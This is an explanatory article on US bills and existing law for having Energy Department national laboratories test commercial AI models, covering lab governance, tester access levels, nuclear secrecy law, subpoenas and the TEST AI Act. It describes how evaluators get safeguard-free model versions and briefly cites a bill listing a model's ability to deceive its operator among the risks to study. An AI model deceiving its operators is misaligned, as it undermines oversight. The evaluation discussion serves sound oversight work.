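# Legislation authorizing Energy Department laboratories to test commercial AI models

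## What the national laboratories are and what testing a model involves

The United States Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, research institutions whose work ranges from particle physics to the design of nuclear warheads. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed that these laboratories test artificial intelligence systems, including models that private companies build and sell. The proposals range from a testbed pilot for AI that federal agencies use (the TEST AI Act) to a ban on releasing a model whose developer refuses classified testing. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which bills usually define by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's spending. The debate also concerns what legal authority the department needs before it can test a private company's system, and whether Congress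 can require companies to submit to such testing.

### Who owns and runs the laboratories

The government owns all 17 laboratories but runs only the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors run the other 16, as Anderson explained in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, written while he was NETL's director. Gallo (2026) lists the contractors in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report. Iowa State University runs Ames, which spent $38.7 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia, which spent $4.58 billion. Battelle, a nonprofit research company, runs Pacific Northwest under a contract that dates from 1964.

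The arrangement goes back to the Second World War, when officials believed that federal rules on pay and hiring kept good scientists away. Contractors do not have to follow many of those rules. Federal procurement regulations also let such a center see sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, the center must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

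These conditions matter to AI companies because a company that submits an unreleased model gives its trade secrets to people who work for a university or another company. The statutes behind the laboratory contracts, mainly the Atomic Energy Act and the technology-transfer laws, determine what outside work a laboratory may accept.

### The weapons laboratories and NNSA

Three of the 17 are nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear core, or "physics package", of every US warhead, while Sandia does weapon engineering and integration. Los Alamos employs about 12,800 people, Livermore 8,600 and Sandia 14,200. By Gallo's figures, the three spent about $10.7 billion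 of the $21.3 billion in federal research money that the 16 contractor-run laboratories spent in fiscal 2024, or about half.

The three laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up inside the Energy Department in 2000 to look after the nuclear stockpile. About 2,000 federal employees oversee a contractor workforce spread over the laboratories and the plants and sites that make, assemble and test weapon parts. The Department of Energy (2025) put that workforce at roughly 65,500 in its budget request for fiscal 2026.

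Congress limited the rest of the department's control over NNSA. Under the NNSA Act, the agency's Administrator is an Under Secretary who answers to the Secretary of Energy, and the Secretary can delegate that control only to the Deputy Secretary (Department of Energy, 2024). Under sections 2409 and 2410 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, only the Secretary and NNSA's own officials within the department can direct NNSA's contractors, and the Secretary may move a function out of NNSA or abolish one of its units only in narrow circumstances.

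An official in the department's Office of Science, which funds many of the civilian laboratories, cannot order a Los Alamos physicist to test a chatbot. The Secretary also cannot freely gather the weapons laboratories' AI testers into a new department-wide office. Whether a bill assigns testing to "the Secretary" or to the NNSA Administrator therefore affects who directs the work.

### Why legislators look to them

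The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, states in its opening findings that the laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The National Nuclear Security Administration runs classified and unclassified supercomputers to keep the nuclear stockpile reliable without test explosions. It also holds what the bill describes as the world's foremost datasets on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons. The bill called for the department to study dangers that include a model's ability to help generate nuclear weapons information, produce text at a given level of classification, help write malware and deceive its operator.

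Findings in a bill are advocacy, and some of these can also be used to argue against it. The sponsors praised the department for developing its own advanced AI models, which means it would be testing other developers' work while being a developer itself. The weapons laboratories also have a mixed security record. Gallo recounts that two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, and that mishandled classified data and a laser accident closed the laboratory for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million. A company would have reason to ask about both issues before handing over its most valuable asset.

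The laboratories' nuclear knowledge is harder to replace than their computers or staff. Many universities and private firms test whether a model writes malware, but only people with the right clearances can say whether its account of a warhead is correct. Most of those people work for NNSA, its laboratories or the military. On its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Department of Energy describes its own adversarial testing of models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and against cyber threats to the power grid.

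### What a tester can be given

A few terms recur in the bills. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is less structured, with experts trying any means they can think of to make the model fail or give dangerous help. A testbed is a controlled facility with the computers, data and tools for this work. In a classified evaluation, the questions, answers or results are secret, so only people with security clearances can run it, in approved facilities.

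How much any of these tests can show depends on what the company hands over. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks levels of access based on company reports, testing standards and the technical literature. The researchers ran no experiments, so their claims about what deeper access reveals rest on the studies they collected.

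The lowest level of access is the public product, where the tester sees what any customer sees, including refusals. If the model declines to explain how a weapon works, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to. Limits on how many questions a user may send can also keep the tester from gathering enough answers for a statistically sound result. And because the product is already public, the testing comes too late to affect its release.

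The next step up is a version without safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that screen questions and answers. For a tester, a company can supply a version without the refusal training and switch the filters off. This makes it much easier to tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to, especially if the tester can also read the model's written-out reasoning. NIST (2026), the Commerce Department's standards institute, reported that developers frequently give such versions to CAISI, the department's center for testing frontier models (formerly the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 renamed CAISSI).

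The tester still sees only what the model happens to write. If a model gives a dangerous correct answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A tester with access to the model's internals can read those probabilities and work out how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues put this kind of access in a middle tier, along with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, so it gives a better idea of the most a determined misuser could get from the model.

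At the top tier of access, the tester can also inspect and alter the model's internal states while it runs, which may expose behavior that no amount of questioning would. Greater access also increases the risk to the company. A skilled outsider can infer details of a model's size and design from output probabilities alone, and with more access could perhaps recover some of its parameters.

The last kind of access is possession of the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can use some of the tools for studying a model's internals without a copy, either through an interface to the company's servers or by working on its premises, and that both arrangements lower the risk of a leak. A laboratory with its own copy can test when it likes, on its own machines,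 without the company seeing the questions. This independence is a convenience in most kinds of testing, but tests involving nuclear questions may be impossible without it.

The length of access matters as much as its depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, yet two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A law that required "access" without specifying its depth or duration could leave a laboratory with little more access than a customer has.

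### Why a nuclear test set must be secret

In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress created a separate category of secret nuclear information called Restricted Data. The *Restricted Data* entry in the Department of Energy's directives defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Because the category is defined by subject matter, information can fall within it before any official has marked it as classified, a feature lawyers call "born secret". On a literal reading, the category could include text that an AI model writes.

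To test whether a model can spot the flaw in a bomb design, a tester needs a question that contains a flawed design and an answer key that identifies the flaw. Both are weapons design information. The graded results are also sensitive, because a reader could learn from them which of the model's claims to trust.

The company cannot get the test set just by asking for it. The department lets private permit holders see some Restricted Data, but the federal regulation *Categories of available information*, in the eCFR, excludes Top Secret material and anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons from those permits.

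Testing a model through an interface to the company's servers protects the weights, but the tester would have to send secret questions to an uncleared machine. To avoid that, testers must either run the model in a classified facility or use unclassified stand-in questions and learn less. The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments.

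The following month, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, that it described as the first with enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret Restricted Data. NNSA listed weapons engineering, simulation and its own AI projects among the uses. It did not mention testing companies' models, though a cleared commercial cloud is an obvious place to do that.

Secrecy also limits what a company can do with the result. The company may learn that its model did badly without learning why, and no independent laboratory can repeat the test in public. This is tolerable when the result is only advice, but much harder to defend when the result can block a product.

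### Four degrees of obligation

The proposals differ most in what happens to a company that says no, and in what happens when a model does badly.

| Degree | If the company refuses | If the model does badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing | No legal consequence | The company decides what to do |
| Testing as a term of a contract | It loses the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Compulsory participation | It breaks the law and faces a penalty | It may still release the model |
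| Release approval | It may not release the model | It may not release the model until the government is satisfied |

CAISI's agreements are voluntary. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) traced them to earlier voluntary ones, which the parties renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Contract terms also rest on consent, but a federal agency that buys a model can require testing as a condition of the purchase. Compulsory participation needs a statute that requires developers to submit models for testing but not to pass. Under release approval, a developer needs the government's permission before releasing a model, as drug makers need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling a new drug.

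These categories overlap in practice. If a law forbids release until a laboratory has finished its tests but sets the laboratory no deadline, compulsory participation can work as release approval, because the government can block a model by delaying the tests. A contract term can also come close to compulsion when a company depends heavily on the customer.

### From bill to working program

Even if a bill passes, it may not lead to any testing. An authorization is a law that creates or permits a program, and it usually names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation is the separate law that provides the money. The Department of Energy AI Act would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, but passing it would not by itself have provided any of that money.

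Congress authorizes NNSA's funding in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) and provides it in the annual Energy and Water Development appropriations act, and the two amounts can differ widely. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) compared the House versions for fiscal 2027 as they stood in July 2026. The Armed Services Committee's bill would authorize $32.80 billion, while the Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $27.07 billion.

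Committees also decide which bills move. Each bill goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most go no further. In the Senate, the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources handles the civilian laboratories, Commerce handles NIST, and Armed Services writes the NDAA. A bill to have weapons laboratories test commercial software involves all three committees. Sponsors often try to attach such a bill to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

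Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end dies. Its sponsors must then reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number. The 119th Congress began in January 2025 and ends in early January 2027.

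## Before 2023: the Energy Department's existing legal powers over private AI models

Before 2023, no federal law directed the Energy Department to test private companies' AI models. The department's research powers, most of them decades old, allowed its laboratories to work for companies that asked. It also enforced nuclear secrecy and export laws that might apply to a company even without such a request. A federal agency may spend money only on purposes that Congress has authorized, so a company's consent alone does not give a laboratory the authority to test its model.

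### Research powers that cover a willing company

The oldest powers come from the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which gave them to the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress later abolished that agency, and the powers the act assigns to "the Commission" now belong either to the Secretary of Energy or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.

Section 31 of the act lists research subjects, which in the U.S. Code begin with nuclear processes, the theory and production of atomic energy, and the use of nuclear material for military and other purposes. Section 32 requires the department to study these subjects in its own facilities. A weapons laboratory can plausibly claim to be doing that when it questions a model about implosion physics, but not when it tests whether the model can break into a bank's computers.

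Section 33, as codified in the U.S. Code, lets the department do the listed types of research for others only when it finds private facilities "inadequate for the purpose" and considers the work appropriate to the development of energy. In 1967 Congress also allowed the department to help others with research on public health and safety, again only where private facilities fall short. The department may set its own charges for both kinds of work.

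Testing a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear weapons fits the second branch fairly well, since no private laboratory has the classified answers. Cyber testing fits poorly because private firms already do it. Biological testing probably falls in between, depending on which private laboratories the department counted.

The *Department of Energy Organization Act* of 1977 created the department to "assure a coordinated national energy policy". It lets the Secretary write rules only for functions that Congress has given the office, so the Secretary cannot create an AI testing duty by regulation. The act matters here mainly because it contains a subpoena power.

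The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill, ordered the Energy Secretary to run an AI research program, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code. The program's topics include "trustworthy" AI and its safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security and control. The Secretary must also make laboratory supercomputers available and set up a quick way to approve partnerships that involve sharing sensitive private data.

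Those words easily cover testing a commercial model for safety. But Congress designed a grant program, in which the Secretary awards research money to universities, laboratories, companies and others, and companies have no duty to take part. The named offices include the Office of Science and the Office of Nuclear Energy but not NNSA, which is included only if the Secretary counts it as another "relevant office". The Secretary may accept private money for a project, within limits that appropriations acts set, but may not give a donor special consideration in return.

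Congress authorized $200 million for the program in fiscal 2021, rising each year to $262 million in fiscal 2025, for a total of about $1.15 billion. It authorized no amount for later years. But the instruction to run the program, the department's only general AI mandate, has no end date, and Congress often funds programs whose authorizations have lapsed.

### The contracts, and what each does with money and secrets

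A company that wants a laboratory's help signs one of a few standard contracts. The most collaborative is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which Congress created in the Stevenson-Wydler technology-transfer law. Under the Department of Energy's *Short-Form Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2016), the company signs with the contractor that runs the laboratory. The department does not sign as a party, although one of its contracting officers administers the contractor's own contract.

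In a strategic partnership project, which the department used to call "work for others", a laboratory does a job for a customer. A user agreement gives outside researchers time on a facility such as a supercomputer.

| Contract | Who pays | Who owns the results | Protection for trade secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRADA | Usually both sides; the laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but no cash | Each side can keep its own inventions, and the company has an option to license the laboratory's | The law forbids disclosure of trade secrets the company brings in; the parties can withhold new commercially valuable results for up to five years |
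| Strategic partnership project | The customer, in full | Generally the customer, if it pays with private money, subject to some government rights | Contract terms, under which the customer marks its data as proprietary |
| User agreement, open research | The department provides the facility free | Each side can keep its own inventions, and the researchers publish | Little, since the user is not supposed to rely on secrecy |
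| User agreement, proprietary research | The user, in full | Generally the user | Contract terms, under which the user keeps its data private |

User agreements are the least useful of these for testing, because the visitor does the research. A company could use one to evaluate its own model on a government supercomputer, but nobody independent would examine it.

Under the procurement regulation *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*, a laboratory contractor may take on a strategic partnership project only if its contract has a clause allowing such work, the sponsor reimburses the whole cost, and no department appropriation funds the project directly. The standard clause, which appears in FindLaw's *Strategic Partnership Projects Program (Non–DOE Funded Work)* (2025), bases this authority on the Atomic Energy Act and the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one federal agency buy services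 from another.

Under the Economy Act, a laboratory's customer can be another agency. The Commerce Department could pay Los Alamos to test a model that a company had given to Commerce, and the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) sets the terms for such work. However, a laboratory cannot seek this work in the ordinary way. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE O 481.1D*, an older directive, contractors could not respond to another agency's request for proposals. It also carried over section 33's condition that private facilities be inadequate.

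Trade secrets get their firmest protection under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), because the protection is statutory, but the contract definitions still need care. In the template CRADA that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published (LBNL 2018), "Intellectual Property" covers patents, copyrights and trademarks but not trade secrets, and "Generated Information" means any information produced under the agreement. A company's weights are mostly valuable as a trade secret, so the company must rely on the clauses about proprietary information rather than those about intellectual property. The test results are generated information. Five years of protection would outlast the commercial life of most models, though a record of a model's weaknesses may remain useful to someone attacking its successors.

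The department also cannot rely on a promise of secrecy alone to keep research under section 31 confidential. Under a sentence at the end of that section in the U.S. Code, the department's research arrangements may not stop anyone from spreading scientific or technical information unless another law already prohibits it. The technology-transfer law and the rules on Restricted Data provide that prohibition in the cases they cover.

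### Following one model through a weapons laboratory

A company might ask Los Alamos whether its unreleased model can give useful help with a bomb design. If the company only wants an answer, it would sign a strategic partnership project agreement. If the company and the laboratory want to write a new set of nuclear questions together, a CRADA fits better, as long as the work suits the laboratory's mission. Existing law provides adequate authority to test a model's nuclear capabilities under either contract.

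The Department of Energy reissued its directives on these contracts in 2026. *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) requires department officials to review any project that presents elevated risk or does not use a scope of work they have already approved, and *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026) sets the same rule for CRADAs. The first test of a frontier model on weapons questions would almost certainly need that review. Later tests could go faster once officials have approved a general scope for them.

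Under the partnership contract, the company pays the laboratory to test its model, so the laboratory has no budget for repeating the test after release, when the company has less reason to pay for one. Under a CRADA, the laboratory covers its share from its program money, which at Los Alamos comes mostly from NNSA. Since fiscal 2026, Congress has limited NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions, in a U.S. Code section titled *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*.

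Clearances are also an issue, because the company's engineers know how to run the model while the laboratory's physicists know what questions to ask. An engineer who sits in on the test will see Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act requires a background investigation for that. An exception allows Restricted Data to be revealed in the national interest, but the U.S. Code lists that decision among the few functions the Commission could not delegate to its officers. The company would most likely send its engineers only to set up the software and leave the secret part to the laboratory's staff. Existing law allows this arrangement, though it is slow.

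When a laboratory copies a private company's model weights onto a classified computer, none of the research provisions covers custody of the model. Once the computer has handled secret questions, the laboratory cannot simply return the copy, because it must treat the storage as classified until someone clears or destroys it. If the testers fine-tune the model on secret material to see what it can do, the altered weights may contain weapons information. The company owns the original weights and the government controls the secrets, but no statute settles who owns the altered weights or when the laboratory must destroy them. A contract can settle some of these questions, but it cannot give the company a right to recover something that secrecy law forbids it to possess.

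The nuclear test has a solid legal basis because it is research on a listed subject. To test the model's hacking ability as well, the laboratory needs either a finding that private facilities are inadequate or a place for that test in the Secretary's AI research program. Both grounds are arguable, and a cautious laboratory lawyer might refuse to approve the hacking test.

The laboratory, an NNSA contractor, writes a full classified report for the agency and probably a short unclassified summary for the company. Whether NNSA may pass the report to a regulator, an intelligence agency or officials choosing a software supplier depends on the contract and on general government rules. The research provisions do not prohibit using the results of a voluntary test against the company, and they do not give it immunity.

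The company may release the model even if the summary is unfavorable. No research statute gives the department power to delay a release, so officials would have to use the laws on nuclear secrets to do so.

### Subpoenas for a company that refuses

The Energy Secretary can demand information from private companies. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary the subpoena powers of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and antitrust agency, for all functions that the 1977 act assigned to the department. A dispute about gasoline clarified how far this power extends.

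In 1978 Congress ordered the Energy Department to study whether large oil companies were subsidizing their own gas stations. The law had no provision on subpoenas, and the senator who sponsored the study seems to have assumed the department wouldn't issue any. The department served subpoenas on nine oil companies anyway. Six negotiated terms, but Exxon, Shell and Marathon refused, arguing that the department could use such subpoenas only to investigate particular suspected violations.

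In *United States v. Exxon Corporation* (1980), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the subpoenas, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority found nothing in the law that limited the subpoena power to enforcement cases, so the department could use it for a broad study of an industry. Congress did not need to grant the power again for such a study, because the department's general duties already covered it.

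That reasoning supports an AI study by the Secretary only if the study falls within a function Congress has assigned. The court relied on the department's duties to promote competition in energy and gather energy data. A study of how much electricity data centers use would qualify, and a study of AI attacks on the power grid might. A general study of frontier model safety probably would not.

Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act contains its own subpoena power. The U.S. Code extends it to any information the agency thinks necessary for exercising "any authority provided in this chapter", which includes the control of Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could therefore subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs on suspicion that the model was disclosing nuclear secrets.

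They are probably right about a developer's records, since either power reaches testimony and documents, and the company's own red-teaming reports are plainly documents. A court might also accept that model weights, which are a computer file, are a document, but testing requires more than having the file. Testers want a version without safeguards, software that can run it and someone who can fix it when it breaks. A subpoena for documents does not require a company to build that version or software.

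The appeals court also let each oil company mark its most sensitive papers "extremely confidential" and keep them in its own Washington offices, where officials could read them. Papers that stayed there would generally not become agency records, so the public could not request them under the Freedom of Information Act. An AI company served with a subpoena for its weights would surely ask for the same treatment. Under that arrangement, the department would have to test the model on the company's premises, without its secret test questions.

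Another clause of section 161 lets the agency require reports on, and inspect, "activities and studies" of the kinds that section 31 covers. A company that tests its own model on bomb physics is arguably carrying out such a study. But Congress wrote the clause with reactors and nuclear laboratories in mind, and a court would have to read it generously to apply it to a software company.

### Whether secrecy law reaches a model

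Restricted Data is secret no matter who produces it. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate this data with intent to injure the United States or give another country an advantage, or with reason to believe the data will be used to do either. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment if there is intent and ten years if there is only reason to believe. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the act, and a court could in principle block the release of an AI model this way.

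The government tried to use these powers against a publisher once, in 1979, when the Energy Department sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from interviews and public sources. As Zhang and Henderson recount, the government conceded that much of the science was public but argued that the danger lay in setting out concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case some months later, after other publications had printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

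That argument applies to AI with little change, because language models combine scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model that writes out bomb-building instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from public sources. They also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used open literature to design a bomb on paper in 1976. The government then classified his work, and an AI system's answer could presumably be Restricted Data for the same reason.

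The precedent does not fully support Zhang and Henderson's conclusion that courts would very likely hold developers liable. The *Progressive* order was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other courts. The magazine's editors also knew exactly what they were about to print, while a developer knows only that a user might get a dangerous answer from its model. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge more or less assumed the "reason to believe" once the information looked harmful, and that companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that such risks had come substantially closer. But a general warning about future models seems weak evidence of what a company believed about a particular one.

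A failed test at Los Alamos would be much better evidence of what a company knew. If government physicists told the company that its model gives real help with weapons and it released the model anyway, it could hardly claim ignorance. Secrecy law therefore gives a company a reason to avoid the voluntary test, or at least to ask for a promise about prosecution first.

It is harder to determine whether the model itself can contain Restricted Data. The weights contain no passages about bombs, although the right question may produce one. Zhang and Henderson propose that the answer depend on whether the information can be retrieved. If a company publishes weights from which anyone can extract weapons information, the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. If the company keeps the weights on its servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the outputs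 are Restricted Data.

A filter has some practical appeal, but information is Restricted Data because of its subject, which hiding the information does not change. If the information is in the weights, an uncleared company may already possess Restricted Data, on uncleared computers, with uncleared staff. The filter would bear on whether the company had *communicated* the data, which is the question in a prosecution. Zhang and Henderson themselves describe the available safeguards as fairly porous.

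Models often state wrong answers confidently, and the statutory definition covers "all data" on weapon design without requiring that the data be accurate. Read literally, it would make a model's botched bomb design a secret. A narrower reading would require someone to decide which answers are correct, and the department would reveal something about weapon design each time it announced a decision. The same problem arises in court, where the government might have to explain why an answer is dangerous in order to ban it.

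Even on the broadest reading, these laws prohibit disclosing secrets but do not require that models be tested. To get an injunction, the government needs evidence that a model will disclose secrets, and the best evidence comes from testing it. Without the company's cooperation, officials could only test the public product or issue a subpoena.

### Export rules on nuclear technology

Part 810 of the department's regulations controls help that Americans give to nuclear programs abroad. It is based on section 57 of the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorization. The rules authorize much of this help in advance for some friendly countries, but for other countries a company must apply to the department for specific permission. Willful violations are crimes, ordinarily punishable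 by up to ten years in prison.

The regulation covers equipment and technical data for the nuclear fuel cycle, such as reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. An answer about warhead design would come under secrecy law instead. Suppose a user in a country without advance authorization asks a model how to arrange centrifuges and gets a detailed, correct reply. If a chatbot's answer counts as a transfer by the company, the developer would have sent controlled technology abroad, even if it had never heard of the user.

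It is doubtful that the Energy Department's Part 810 rules cover technical information written by an AI model. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, has examined the same problem in the two main sets of export rules, which the State Department administers for arms and the Commerce Department for goods with both civil and military uses. Frontier models can probably write controlled technical information, but those rules are designed for discrete transfers, in which somebody knows what is going to whom. Part 810's application process is designed for the same kind of transfer.

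The regulation also exempts publicly available information. Most of a model's information about centrifuges comes from public documents, so most of its answers would be exempt. A correct synthesis that no one has published might not be. If the developer released the weights openly, the exemption would become circular, because the release itself would make everything in them available to the public.

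If the department decided that a model fell under Part 810, it could make a test a condition of the export permit, which would give it leverage that the other statutes don't provide. The decision would be hard to make quickly. The U.S. Code bars the energy secretary from delegating section 57 authorizations for enrichment and reprocessing.

So far the Commerce Department's export powers have mattered more. After Anthropic withdrew its Mythos models in 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss described the applicable law as executive orders and Commerce export directives, with no overarching federal regulations. The government acted after the models were released, and the firm noted that a later intervention may fail if outsiders already have the weights. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration relied on in 2023, is a separate power that is not limited to nuclear matters.

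### What a new statute would add

Legal scholars have mostly treated the Atomic Energy Act as a model for new AI law and have not claimed that it already authorizes much. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use it as a precedent for an agency that could classify dangerous AI research, and insist that Congress must grant the agency's authority. The department needs less authority than that to test AI models.

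The simplest addition is a standing mission to evaluate AI systems for national security risks. One sentence in the law would let the department test without first finding that private facilities are inadequate, and would cover cyber and biological tests that now have to be justified as energy or safety research. It would also have to name who is in charge. Congress left NNSA out of the offices it listed for the 2020 program, which matters because the Secretary has limited control over the weapons laboratories.

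Companies that pay for their own tests have some control over the questions the laboratory studies, and they can stop paying. With an appropriation, the department would be the customer instead and could choose which models to examine, repeat a test after an update and keep cleared staff on hand between company-funded tests.

Congress could protect submitted material by extending what CRADAs already provide. It could exempt submitted models from public records requests regardless of the contract, and set penalties for laboratory employees who leak them. The federal criminal law against disclosing trade secrets is written mainly for government employees, and most laboratory staff work for contractors. Congress could also decide what happens to a copy of a model that has been exposed to secret data, and whether the government may prosecute a company based on a test it volunteered for, which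 may be the first thing the company's lawyers ask about.

None of this compels a developer to submit a model. A duty to do so would need its own terms, including which developers it covers, which version they must supply, how long the laboratory may keep it and the penalty for refusing. Only this addition raises serious constitutional objections, because the others impose nothing on a company that chooses not to participate.

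## 2023 to 2025: Senate bills to build testing programs without duties on companies

In 2023 and 2024, senators introduced two bills that would have filled some gaps in existing law, mainly by creating a mission to test AI systems and, in one case, funding it. Under the TEST AI Act, NIST would build AI testbeds with help from the national laboratories. Under the Department of Energy AI Act, the Secretary of Energy would run a large AI research program that included work on AI risks. Neither would have required companies to do anything. Both died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The TEST AI Act's sponsors introduced a new version that May, and it was still in committee in June 2026.

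### The TEST AI Act of 2023

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced S. 3162, the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act, on October 30, 2023, with Senators Dick Durbin, John Thune, Marsha Blackburn, Jim Risch and Peter Welch. Luján, Durbin, Risch and Blackburn had founded the Senate National Labs Caucus earlier that year. The laboratories helped shape the bill, which would bring them work. According to his office's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*, Luján spent months discussing the idea with NIST, the Energy Department and several laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia.

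The U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2024) contains both the bill's introduced text and the text that the Senate Commerce Committee later substituted for it. The short bill would have replaced an existing subsection on AI testbeds in NIST's governing statute. The introduced text would have required NIST's director to set up testbeds in coordination with the Secretary of Energy. Testers would have used them to develop safeguards, study how people might misuse AI systems and find the conditions in which systems fail. The Secretaries of Commerce and Energy would also have had to sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between agencies, giving NIST and other agencies the access they needed to the Energy Department's staff and facilities.

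The memorandum had to let agencies use the laboratories to test AI that the agencies themselves used and to conduct "Federal oversight of commercial uses" of AI. It also had to provide for testbeds, including a classified one "as necessary", to help prevent the misuse of AI, particularly misuse that could spread weapons of mass destruction. The agencies would assess the risks of misuse each year.

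The oversight clause would have let regulators use the laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, which reviews medical devices that contain AI, could have asked a laboratory to help examine one. But the clause gave no agency new power over companies. A regulator could have sent a laboratory only what its own statutes let it obtain, and in 2023 no federal regulator had general authority over frontier models. NIST would still have needed a developer's agreement to test a frontier model before release.

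The sponsors justified pairing the two agencies by their different skills. In a one-page summary of the bill, Senator Ben Ray Luján's office credited NIST with experience in managing AI risks and called the Energy Department the only agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. The computing argument is weaker than it looks, because testers only have to run a frontier model, not train it, and can do so on the developer's own servers. The data argument is stronger, at least for nuclear questions, because the department has classified material that private testers cannot get.

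The sponsors also described the bill differently. Luján promised more reliable "commercial and federal AI systems" in his summary, and Durbin spoke of outlining necessary oversight. Blackburn mentioned only AI that federal agencies use, and the version the Commerce Committee approved was closer to her narrower description.

### What the Commerce Committee changed

The committee replaced the whole text, and its chair, Maria Cantwell, reported the new version to the Senate on December 17, 2024. The new version replaced the open-ended testbeds with a pilot program to assess whether such testbeds were feasible and advisable. NIST and the Energy Department would run the pilot jointly, starting within a year of enactment, which gave the department a larger formal role than it had in the 2023 text. The pilot's "primary focus" would be AI systems that federal agencies used or were evaluating for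 future use. The committee dropped the yearly assessments of misuse and the clause on overseeing commercial uses.

The word "primary" left some room for testing a commercial model with no federal customer. The committee also provided for "blue-teaming", which it defined as checking a system for weaknesses and offering fixes to organizations that need an independent review of its security. A company could have asked for this service, but the text did not require the testbeds to provide it to companies, and the committee did not settle who would pay.

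The committee kept the classified testbed but changed what it would test for. In 2023 the stated purpose was to prevent misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help make a weapon. Under the committee's text, testers would look for "cybersecurity, data, and network vulnerabilities" that could endanger critical infrastructure or national security if exploited. A model that explains bomb design to anyone who asks is dangerous, but its ability to do so is not obviously a vulnerability of this kind. Because the committee named the spread of weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger, a laboratory lawyer could probably still have justified testing models for nuclear risks, with some argument.

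The committee also defined national security as protection from foreign aggression and expressly excluded the general welfare. A model's ability to help a domestic extremist poison a town's residents would not fit that definition well, unless the attack used the water supply or other critical infrastructure.

The agencies had to develop measures of the pilot's success within a year of starting it, then evaluate it within three years and every year after that. The program would end seven years after enactment. If the agencies used all the time allowed, Congress would receive the first evaluation in year four, three years before the program ended.

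A provision at the end of the committee's version would have repealed the existing subsection on testbeds in NIST's statute. The 2023 bill would have strengthened that subsection. Under the committee's version, NIST would have had no provision on AI testbeds once the pilot expired.

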